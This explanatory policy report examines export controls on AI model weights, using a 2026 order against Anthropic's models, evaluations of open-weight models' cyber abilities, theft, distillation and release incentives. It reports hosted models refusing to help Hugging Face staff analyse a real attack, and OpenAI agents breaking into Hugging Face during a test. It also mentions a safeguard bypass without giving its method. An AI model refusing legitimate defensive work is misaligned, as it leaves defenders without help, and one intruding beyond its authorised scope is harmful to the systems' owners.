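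A developer of open-weight models could not meet a condition like this. Anthropic could add a classifier because every request to Fable 5 passes through its servers, but an open-weight developer cannot add one to copies that other people are already running. A requirement for safeguards that hold up against determined users would therefore, in practice, forbid publishing the weights of any model it covered.

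### The argument over the order

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the fullest public defence of the order. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the bypass was serious, and that officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Anthropic refused and that the government imposed the export control reluctantly, as a last resort. An official gave Axios a similar account, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told Congress that the restrictions were based on national security concerns. MLex's *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* reports that he also called them a step towards common standards.

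Anthropic's own claims about its models support the government on this point. It says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept the public from using those abilities in a product that, by Anthropic's count, was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. An official who believed the safeguards had failed badly would not have wanted to spend months writing a regulation.

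The evidence of a serious failure is questionable. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the results it had seen were minor and available from other models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions, which matter to them because defenders use the same abilities to find and repair flaws. A researcher quoted in R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* called the order an "own goal".

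The choice of target also made people suspicious. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. If those abilities were too dangerous for foreigners to have, the government should have worried about the other models too.

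Rozenshtein, who is less hostile to the order than many critics, thinks it had at least a plausible legal basis, unlike the Pentagon's action. In his view, whether a ban on all foreign access was justified depends on how well the safeguards worked. He wants Congress to set standards and a procedure for any future restriction. Anthropic doesn't disagree in principle. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

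Sacks's account of the refused request matters because an emergency letter is easier to defend if the company turned down a reasonable request to fix the problem. But such a refusal would only justify acting quickly on 12 June. It would not explain why the department never published its reasons, even after it lifted the controls.

### OpenAI's staged release

Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, feared that the government could use the same power against other developers, such as OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

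Three days after Legion sued, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners approved by the government, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports. OpenAI said it had shown the government what the models could do before launch and limited the release at the government's request. It called the limit a short-term step and expected to widen access within weeks, while working with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases.

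OpenAI reportedly accepted government approval rights over certain customers, according to National Law Review, which lists the arrangement alongside the letters to Anthropic. Nobody has reported an is-informed letter to OpenAI, and it may have been willing to cooperate anyway. But its executives had just seen Anthropic lose its two best models on a Friday evening. If the threat of a letter was part of the reason OpenAI agreed, the government got much of what a licensing system would give it without having to defend its legal theory.

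### Allied governments and their companies

The order made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, yet British users lost access to the model along with everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. Some of them had been using the models to defend their own networks. An article from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) said Europeans were angry and the order harmed the people who protect computer systems.

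President Emmanuel Macron raised the matter at the G7 summit in France that month, at a lunch with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. He warned that if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off ...", it would hurt both the economies that build on American AI and the American companies. A second CEPA article argued that the cyber risk was overstated and agreed that doubts about American suppliers were now justified.

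The 2025 rule had also annoyed allies, but it had let them keep using American models over the internet. A bank in Warsaw that relied on this access could lose the model because of a letter it was not allowed to read, even if it kept its data in Poland and had a long contract with an American provider. Woodward and Rogoyski want smaller states to negotiate guarantees of access in advance. Nobody had such a guarantee in June, and Lutnick's first exceptions, made two weeks into the shutdown, went to American organisations.

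## How others can obtain comparable models despite a control

The foreign companies that lost Fable 5 in June 2026, and anyone the government was trying to stop, could look for a substitute good enough for their purpose. They could download a model that a foreign developer had published, train their own, steal the weights of a closed model, or train a new model on a closed one's answers. A control on weights delays them only while all of these routes are slow, and American export law has little influence over most of them.

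### Open-weight models from China

Many of the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies. In mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the tokens processed on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, according to National Law Review. Alibaba's Qwen models had passed a billion downloads, and about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face were built from one of them. The OpenRouter figure probably overstates Chinese models' share of global AI use, since big customers of OpenAI and Anthropic tend to buy from those companies directly.

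American export law can do little about these releases. Downloading a model from a Chinese server is an import, and export law governs what leaves the United States or what foreigners make with American technology. Even when BIS claimed authority over weights trained abroad on American-designed chips, it excluded published weights. Limits on chip sales may delay a Chinese developer's next model, but they don't affect models it has already trained.

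When BIS began considering sales of H200-class chips to China case by case in January 2026, it asked for a commitment that cloud companies receiving the chips would not transfer weights trained on them. A Chinese cloud company that kept this commitment might hold back a customer's model. But the commitment would not cover developers that trained on other chips, and if a company broke it, nobody could recall the weights.

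The Entity List has not stopped releases either. BIS added the Beijing company Z.ai, then called Zhipu, to the list in January 2025. In June 2026 Z.ai published GLM-5.2, which CAISI (2026) judged was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Evaluators usually measure how far an open-weight model trails closed ones by counting the months between its release and that of the first closed model of similar ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares models using an index that combines many benchmarks. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The difference was 8 points on the index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

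CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's testing centre, found a longer gap for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which performed about as well as GPT-5, then eight months old. CAISI uses models' test results to estimate how able each model is and how hard each question is. The test covers cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and includes questions that CAISI has not made public. GLM-5.2 narrowed the gap two months later, matching a closed model released six months before it overall and one released four months before it on cyber tasks.

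AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers only cyber tasks. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months earlier. In a long simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. The institute had measured gaps of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seemed to be closing. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that puts the cyber gap for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months.

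| Date | Evaluator | Ability measured | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | Best models, on average | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | Best models since January, on average | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
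| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched closed models that were only two months old. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Private tests may overstate it somewhat, because people who run them often use outside hosting companies for Chinese models to keep the questions secret. Those companies may serve a slightly worse version of the model.

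A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. On the scale CAISI used in May, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro should solve it about 7% of the time.

Most of these figures also count from a closed model's public release, so a developer that keeps its best model from the public has a longer lead than the table shows. In April 2026 AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had recorded, in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warned that its measured gap did not predict whether open-weight developers could repeat them.

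### The assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI offered hosted access to Kimi K3 from 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested the model together and published their results on 23 July, before the weights came out. They found that it was better at cyber tasks than GLM-5.2 but far behind the newest closed models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

One of their tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

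The other was "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

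UK AISI / CAISI called the results preliminary and gave several reasons for caution:

- Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, they ran only a selection of their tests. Kimi K3's overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than other models' scores.
- The simulated network had no active defenders or defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms. Its designers had also built in a path for the attacker.
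- The institutes switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure the most they could do. The public gets those models with the safeguards on.

Ten attempts is also a small sample, so one success is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

The difference in safeguards matters most for judging whether one model can substitute for another. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on the network. In July, an attacker might have got more from Kimi K3 than from a closed model that did much better in the tests but refused such requests.

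The assessment also dates quickly. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. Starting from a published fix is a different task from ExploitBench, so the results are not directly comparable.

### Training a comparable model

Few developers outside the United States and China can train a model near the frontier. Those two countries control roughly 90% of the computing power used to develop frontier models, according to National Law Review. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the cost of the most advanced training grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, which is a factor of 8 to 43 over three years. Many governments that want their own model therefore start with someone else's. The United Arab Emirates' K2 Think, for example,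 was built on Alibaba's Qwen.

A control on American weights is a minor obstacle to a developer that can afford to train its own model. It denies the developer a finished model to study and build on, but published models can serve that purpose. American controls on chips have more effect, although developers have learned to train comparable models with fewer operations than BIS's threshold for weights might suggest.

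Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese developer Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, which it published in January 2026. That is about a seventeenth of the threshold in the 2025 rule. The model scored 148.2 on Epoch's index, while GPT-5 had scored 150.0, a difference smaller than the margin of error on each score. Epoch puts GPT-5's training at 6.6 × 10^25 operations, but labels that estimate speculative. Moonshot therefore came close to GPT-5 within six months, with less than a tenth of the computing by Epoch's estimates. If the estimate for GPT-5 is right, that model was also below the threshold, and OpenAI could have exported its weights without a licence under 4E091.

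A developer can save a great deal of computing by learning from other companies' models, so Moonshot's low figure doesn't prove that it built its model unaided.

### Stolen weights

Someone who steals weights is already breaking the law and won't apply for an export licence. The law can still make theft harder by limiting how many copies companies make of the weights they hold and setting security standards for those copies. The 2025 rule would have done this, but only for copies abroad, and BIS has since repealed it.

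The best-documented leaks came from people the developer had trusted with a copy. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. In January 2024 an early version of a Mistral model appeared online, and the company said an employee of a customer had leaked it. A licensing system with strict storage rules might prevent some such leaks by reducing the number of people who hold a copy.

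Prosecutors can use other laws against employees who steal. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken documents about the company's AI chips and supercomputers, not weights, while working with companies in China. The case shows that such theft happens, but one conviction is little evidence of how often it succeeds, and a company may not know it has lost a file.

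Open-weight models limit what a thief gains. If an equally good model will be free to download in six months, a criminal group that steals one now gains only a six-month head start. An intelligence service that wants to be ahead of everyone else may care a lot about those six months, and it is also the kind of thief that security standards are least likely to stop.

### Learning from a closed model's answers

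A developer without access to a closed model's weights can still send it many questions and train another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. This is normal when a company uses its own models or published ones whose licence allows it. Most providers of closed models forbid customers from using the answers to build a competing product.

Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had distilled its Claude models on a large scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot. Anthropic competes with these companies and favours tighter chip controls, so it has an interest in making the accusation. Its count also doesn't show how much the exchanges improved the companies' models.

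Nobody has published a good measure of the improvement. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* suggests that distillation may explain why the model was much weaker at exploits than American models. That would make sense if the closed models refused to write exploits, since a model distilled from them cannot learn from answers they never gave. But Moonshot may also have put less effort into training for cyber tasks.

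A control on weights does not prevent distillation, because the weights never leave the provider's servers. The June 2026 order could have hindered distillation, since it covered hosted access. But it would have cut off a Portuguese hospital along with a Chinese laboratory, and it would still have depended on Anthropic's ability to identify its customers. Anthropic already barred users in China when the fraudulent accounts got through. Better identity checks and monitoring would do more to prevent distillation than a wider licence requirement, and a provider can introduce them without a change in the law.

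### Adding up the routes

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts all of these routes into one mathematical model. Each route gives a group of people some chance per year of obtaining a substitute. He represents that chance by a rate and assumes that it stays the same over time. If the routes are independent, their rates add up to a total, λ. The chance that the group has a substitute after t years is then

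1 − e^(−λt),

and the average wait is 1/λ years.

His baseline rate for sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, is 0.95, which gives an average wait of 1.05 years. For defenders, by which he means the many scattered organisations and volunteers who maintain and protect software, the rate is 0.70 and the average wait is 1.43 years. He chose these values for illustration and did not estimate them from data.

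Because the rates add, closing one route may achieve little. Commey does not say how much of each rate comes from theft, so this example assumes, for illustration, that theft supplies 0.20 of the adversaries' 0.95. If a new law halves the rate of theft, the total falls to 0.85 and the average wait rises by about six weeks, from 1.05 to 1.18 years. Stopping theft completely would raise it to 1.33 years. If theft were the only route, halving its rate would double the average wait, from five years to ten.

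Judging by the measured gaps, even six weeks may be an overestimate. Suppose open releases alone supply a good enough substitute after six months on average, a rate of 2 per year, and theft adds 0.20 as before. Halving the rate of theft then lengthens the average wait by about eight days.

Commey's model treats each group's wait as independent of the others', but when Moonshot publishes an AI model, attackers and defenders can all download it on the same day. Commey acknowledges that he leaves out such shared shocks. He also assumes that a group either has an adequate substitute or has nothing, and that the developer sticks to its announced policy. The first of these assumptions is too simple, because Kimi K3 might be an adequate substitute for attacking a poorly defended company but not for taking over a fully updated browser.

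### Who has to wait

A control delays everyone who has no other way to get the capability, including the people it is supposed to protect. Commey proves that in his mathematical model, withholding gives sophisticated adversaries more time with the capability than defenders, after discounting later years, exactly when the adversaries obtain it at a higher rate. A state agency that can steal weights or pay intermediaries for access is plausibly faster than a volunteer who maintains free software, though defenders could be faster in a different setting.

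It does not follow that the developer should publish. With his baseline rates, and a third group whose rate is close to zero, the position after one year looks like this:

| Group | Has a substitute if the developer withholds | Added by immediate release |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 39 percentage points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 percentage points |
| Opportunistic attackers | Almost none | Almost 100 percentage points |

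If a model is equally useful to defenders and sophisticated adversaries, releasing it helps the defenders more. But release most helps opportunistic attackers, who would misuse a model if it were easy to get but can't steal one or train their own. Whether release does more good than harm depends on how many of these attackers there are, how much damage they do, and how much protection defenders build with their new access. Commey counts the inability to recall the weights as a separate drawback.

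He compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, publication with safeguards, and publication with almost no safeguards. At his baseline values, early access for defenders does slightly better than publication with safeguards, and controlled access comes third. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publication with safeguards does best in 43.6% and controlled access in 18.3%, though these shares are not probabilities. When he widens the range of assumptions, controlled access does best in 32.3%, and it does far better when opportunistic misuse is severe.

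Early access helps defenders only if they use the time. With Commey's baseline rates and a one-year head start, the chance that a selected defender has protection in place before adversaries find a substitute is about 70%. Commey shows that this chance can fall to 11% if the defender works more slowly and the adversary finds substitutes much faster. A control that delays adversaries by a few months therefore does some good if hospitals and software companies spend those months fixing their systems.

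### Does restriction move the risk elsewhere?

Some critics argue that restriction can also make oversight worse. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that people who lose access to a supervised service turn to unapproved tools, foreign providers or smuggled chips, which nobody monitors. He is concerned about restriction without "governed alternatives", and thinks monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more users under oversight.

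His evidence is suggestive. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had prohibited. This shows that people get around employers' bans, but a control on a closed model is much harder to get around. He also cites a network that the Justice Department had broken up by December 2025, after it smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips.

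A better example for his case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which runs the model-sharing platform. OpenAI's own agents broke into its systems during a test. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with hosted commercial models, the models refused because the material contained real attack commands. Commey recounts that the staff finished the job on their own machines with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Law had nothing to do with the refusals, but the defenders still had to rely on an open-weight model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports the argument of Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos, a critic, calls that overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week,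 as a ransomware group can.

The best reply to Gomes is that opportunistic attackers can't get around a restriction so easily. A foreign intelligence service can steal a frontier model, but a teenager who wants to attack a school can't, so a restriction may stop him even if it doesn't stop the intelligence service.

The reply is convincing for abilities that no open-weight model has yet. It is much weaker once somebody publishes a good enough model, because downloading is the one route that opportunistic attackers can use. Hardware requirements keep some of them out for a while. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 specialised processors for running Kimi K3, and few amateurs own that many. But they can pay a hosting company a low price for access. AISI estimated from advertised prices that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with the closed model Claude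 Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek V4 Pro got much less far.

A control on a closed model can keep it from opportunistic attackers for roughly as long as the gap between closed and open models lasts. Evidence from 2026 suggests this is four to eight months for most purposes, and perhaps longer for abilities that only the newest closed models have.

### China's power over its own developers

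The Chinese government could do more than the American one to lengthen that gap. China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers technology as well as goods, and a separate catalogue lists technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, while the United States was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, Beijing added personalised recommendation technology and some speech and language technology to the catalogue. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, complied with China's export rules.

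Beijing could therefore require Chinese developers to get permission before publishing the weights of their best models. Unlike an American control, this would bind the companies that make most of the leading open-weight models. In the invented example, suppose foreign open releases supply 0.60 of the adversaries' rate of 0.95. If those releases stopped and nobody replaced them, the average wait would rise from 1.05 years to 2.86, a much larger increase than any law against theft could achieve.

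An export ban would work only on future models, because it would give the Chinese government no way to recall copies that people abroad already hold. As Commey points out, China's existing rules on generative AI don't provide one either. They require companies that serve the Chinese public to control content and, in some cases, to pass security assessments. Developers elsewhere could also keep improving the models that Chinese companies had already published, and American companies publish open-weight models of their own.

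Beijing also has reasons not to keep its models closed. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, describes a Chinese strategy built on open development and rapid adoption of AI across the economy. In 2025 the Chinese government proposed a global action plan calling for cross-border open-source communities. The paper leaves open whether China prefers openness or adopted it because American controls left it short of chips. If openness is mainly a response to the shortage, China might share its best models less freely as it gets more chips.

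Some Chinese developers already hold models back without being ordered to. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through hosted access, though the company publishes many other Qwen models. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, then published them.

Woodward and Rogoyski warn smaller states that relying on open-weight models carries more political risk than people commonly assume. A ministry can keep its copy of Kimi K3, but it cannot be sure of getting the next version, and within a year or two it may need a newer model to keep up with attackers.

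## Whether law makes withholding more stable than voluntary restraint

Z.ai, Alibaba and Moonshot mostly decide for themselves whether to publish a model, and so do American developers. A developer might prefer that nobody publish the most capable models and still publish its own, because it expects that a competitor would otherwise publish first and win over the users. The main argument for a law is that it could require every developer to withhold these models, which none of them would keep doing alone.

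### The release game

Suppose two developers, A and B, have each trained a powerful model and must decide whether to publish the weights. The payoffs below are invented and represent everything a developer cares about, including profit, influence and safety. A's payoff is listed first.

| | B withholds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A withholds | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A releases | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B withholds, A gets 3 by withholding and 4 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 1 by withholding and 2 by releasing. A gains 1 by releasing in either case, and so does B. Both therefore release and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had withheld. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising each other to withhold doesn't help, since each developer still gains 1 by breaking the promise.

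A law can change the outcome by making release cost more than it gains. The expected penalty is

(1 − q) × p × f,

where q is the chance that the government drops the law or doesn't enforce it, p is the chance that it detects a violation, and f is the fine, in the same units as the payoffs. If the expected penalty is above 1, each developer does better by withholding, whatever the other does.

Suppose the detection rate p is 0.5 and the fine f is 5. If the developers think there is a 30% chance that the law will lapse or go unenforced, the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.5 × 5 = 1.75, and both withhold. If they think the chance is 70%, the expected penalty is only 0.75, and both release. The tipping point is 60%, where the expected penalty is 1. A law can therefore fail merely because developers expect it to, even if the fine and the detection rate stay the same.

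Developers can keep promises to withhold without a law if they expect to face the same choice with every new model. Suppose A and B each withhold until the other publishes, and publish every model after that. Let each value the next round at a fraction δ of the current one. Withholding for good is worth 3/(1 − δ), and publishing now is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ), so withholding is better if δ is above one half. The promises are easier to keep because nobody can publish a model unnoticed. But they are harder to keep among ten developers than between two, and a developer that expects its next model to decide the competition has little reason to care about later rounds.

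### What the 2025 rule could deter

Publication is the easiest violation to detect, because the developer has to tell people where to find the file. With p at 1 and a fine of 5, a law against publication would work at any q below 0.8. But the 2025 rule set no penalty for publishing, so it would not have deterred even a developer that was sure BIS would enforce it. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* lists published weights first among the rule's exclusions.

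The rule penalised secret transfers of closed weights, which are hard to detect. ECRA caps civil penalties at twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is higher. A developer that sells a copy of its weights for a large price V keeps nearly all of it as profit, because copying a file costs almost nothing. If BIS catches such sales with probability p, the expected civil penalty is at most (1 − q) × p × 2V, so the sale is profitable unless (1 − q) × p is above one half. If q is 0.3, BIS would have to catch more than 71% of such sales to make them unprofitable.

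That calculation leaves out prison and the loss of export privileges, which would deter most executives even if the odds of being caught were much lower. A large developer also has far more to lose than the price of one sale. Still, the odds of being caught may be very low. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union milling machines for making submarine propellers, in breach of Western export controls, and the sale took years to come to light even though the machines weighed many tonnes.

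Most foreign developers face no fine. Suppose A is American, B is Chinese, and only A is subject to the law. B releases its model. A then gets 1 by withholding, or 2 minus the expected penalty by releasing. If that penalty is 1.75, A withholds and gets 1, while B gets 4. Without the law, both would have released and got 2. The law keeps one of the two models closed, which is useful if A's model is the stronger one. But it also leaves A worse off than having no law, so A has good reason to lobby against it, and successful lobbying raises q.

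### Companies that would withhold anyway

The game assumes that every developer gains by releasing, which is doubtful for companies that sell hosted access. Commey writes a private developer's objective as

U = π − χJ,

where π is the profit from a release policy, J is the harm the policy causes over time, and χ is the share of that harm that the developer itself bears. A hosted provider that publishes its weights gives up subscription revenue, usage data and some control over what other companies build on the model. It may therefore withhold for the sake of π even if χ is zero.

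Suppose a developer also loses 2 in sales if it releases its model, on top of the effects already counted. A developer that releases while the other withholds then gets 2 instead of 4, and if both release, each gets 0 instead of 2. Withholding is now better by 1 whatever the other developer does, even without a law. Commey points out that such a company may withhold more than is good for society, because it collects the revenue but doesn't bear the harm to defenders who go without the model.

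Other companies gain much more from publishing. A release can make a company's model the technical standard, or undercut a competitor that charges for something similar. Meta argued that a business could run Llama 3.1 405B on its own machines for about half what OpenAI's GPT-4o cost. If a platform company gains 3 instead of 1 by releasing, an expected penalty of 1.75 won't stop it. Another kind of law could make developers liable for the harm their releases cause, which would raise χ in Commey's formula, though a victim would have to trace the harm to a particular model.

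A ban on publishing weights would do little to constrain Anthropic or OpenAI, which already keep their best weights private because it is profitable. It would matter more if their interests changed. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the leading developers as commercially fragile, borrowing far more than they earn, and think a failing one would probably find a buyer. A company far behind its competitors might publish its best model to hurt the leader, and creditors might sell a company's weights to the highest bidder. A law on transfers would be useful in the second case, because the company's own policy might no longer have much effect.

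WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging a slower pace of development, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed with him. President Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. The executives were discussing the pace of development, not weights, but one possible answer from the game is that each may prefer a payoff of 3 to one of 2 and can get it only if the others are held back too. A less flattering answer is that rules can also burden smaller competitors, and a ban on publishing weights in particular would protect hosted providers from rivals that give their models away.

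### The record of voluntary restraint

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 is an early example of voluntary restraint. The company announced the model in February 2019 but held back the largest version because it feared misuse, and released smaller ones in stages. By Commey's count, it published the largest version's weights 264 days after the announcement. OpenAI had used the time to look for misuse, and it decided for itself when to publish. It has not published the weights of a flagship model since, but in 2025 it published those of two smaller models, called gpt-oss, after testing what they could do if someone fine-tuned them for harm.

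In April 2026 Anthropic limited hosted access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged too dangerous for the public. Only a few dozen security vendors and large technology companies, along with the US government, could test it. According to Mondaq, the model had reportedly found flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades. Two months later Anthropic gave the public access to a successor, Fable 5, with stronger safeguards. It did not release the weights of either model. Nobody outside the company had to agree to the wider access, though Anthropic may well have been right that the safeguards made it safe enough.

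Anthropic had already changed a more general promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the steps it will take, such as stricter tests and tighter security, as its models pass certain levels of capability. In earlier versions, Anthropic also pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported the change as a way to avoid slowing development, and under the new policy Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This fits the release game's prediction that a developer will weaken a promise when it doubts that others will hold back. The pledge was about training rather than publishing, but a promise to withhold weights would be just as easy to rewrite.

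Meta has changed direction on publishing model weights more than once. It published the weights of its Llama models through Llama 4 in 2025, then withheld those of their successor, Muse Spark, when it launched in April 2026. In August it published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, and Mark Zuckerberg called for lower American barriers to open models. No export rule required Meta to withhold Muse Spark's weights or prevented it from publishing Muse Glimmer's.

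Özcan and colleagues complained in 2025 that Meta had published its most advanced models without a public assessment against its own safety framework, although the framework didn't promise one. They also noted that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company is following its framework.

Voluntary restraint looks steady where it matches a company's commercial interest, as when OpenAI and Anthropic withhold the weights of their best models. Promises that put a company at a competitive disadvantage have been less durable. The evidence for this is a few cases, all from companies under unusual pressure, and a company that quietly kept such a promise would attract less attention than one that dropped it.

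### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company is expected to:

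- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works;
- have an outside auditor or evaluator check it too;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of the results.

None of these is a promise to keep weights closed. Meta could sign seven weeks after publishing Muse Glimmer, and it could publish another model without obviously breaking its word, as long as the monitoring and audits were in place.

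The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. No Chinese developer is a party to the accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the document does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, so two companies could pass quite different audits.

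Outside audits make a broken promise more likely to be detected, but there is still no fine. A company would risk embarrassment, and perhaps a complaint from the Federal Trade Commission, which can treat broken public promises as deceptive. The signatories might also face tougher rules later, since the accord says its measures could eventually become law.

On 3 December the companies met administration officials and agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then, according to a White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). It is too early to judge whether the accord has changed what any company does.

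### Letters, regulations, statutes and treaties

Legal controls on model weights have so far been no more stable than voluntary restraint. BIS repealed its only general control on weights without ever enforcing it, and the Commerce Department withdrew its order against Anthropic's models after 18 days. But both were among the easiest kinds of law to undo.

| Instrument | Who can undo it | How quickly | Whom it binds |
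|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | The Commerce Department | Days | One company |
| Regulation | BIS, by a new rule or by not enforcing the old one | Overnight, if BIS stops enforcing it | Anyone dealing in the items it covers |
| Statute | Congress and the president, or two thirds of both houses without him | Usually years, though a president can stop enforcing it at once | Companies in the United States or selling there |
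| International agreement | Each member government, for itself | Often months | The governments that join, and companies through national law |

Courts can also strike down or suspend any of the first three, within the limits of ECRA and the Constitution.

Mondaq warns that BIS's use of letters makes its requirements volatile. National Law Review argues that American restrictions on AI arrive fast, while reversals come slowly or through litigation, but its own cases support only the claim that restrictions arrive fast. Commerce's April 2025 letter to Nvidia about H20 chips applied "for the indefinite future", but the department reversed its position in July without a public document. A letter that is issued suddenly and reversed within months can stop one company from doing one thing, but it gives other developers little reason to plan on withholding their model weights.

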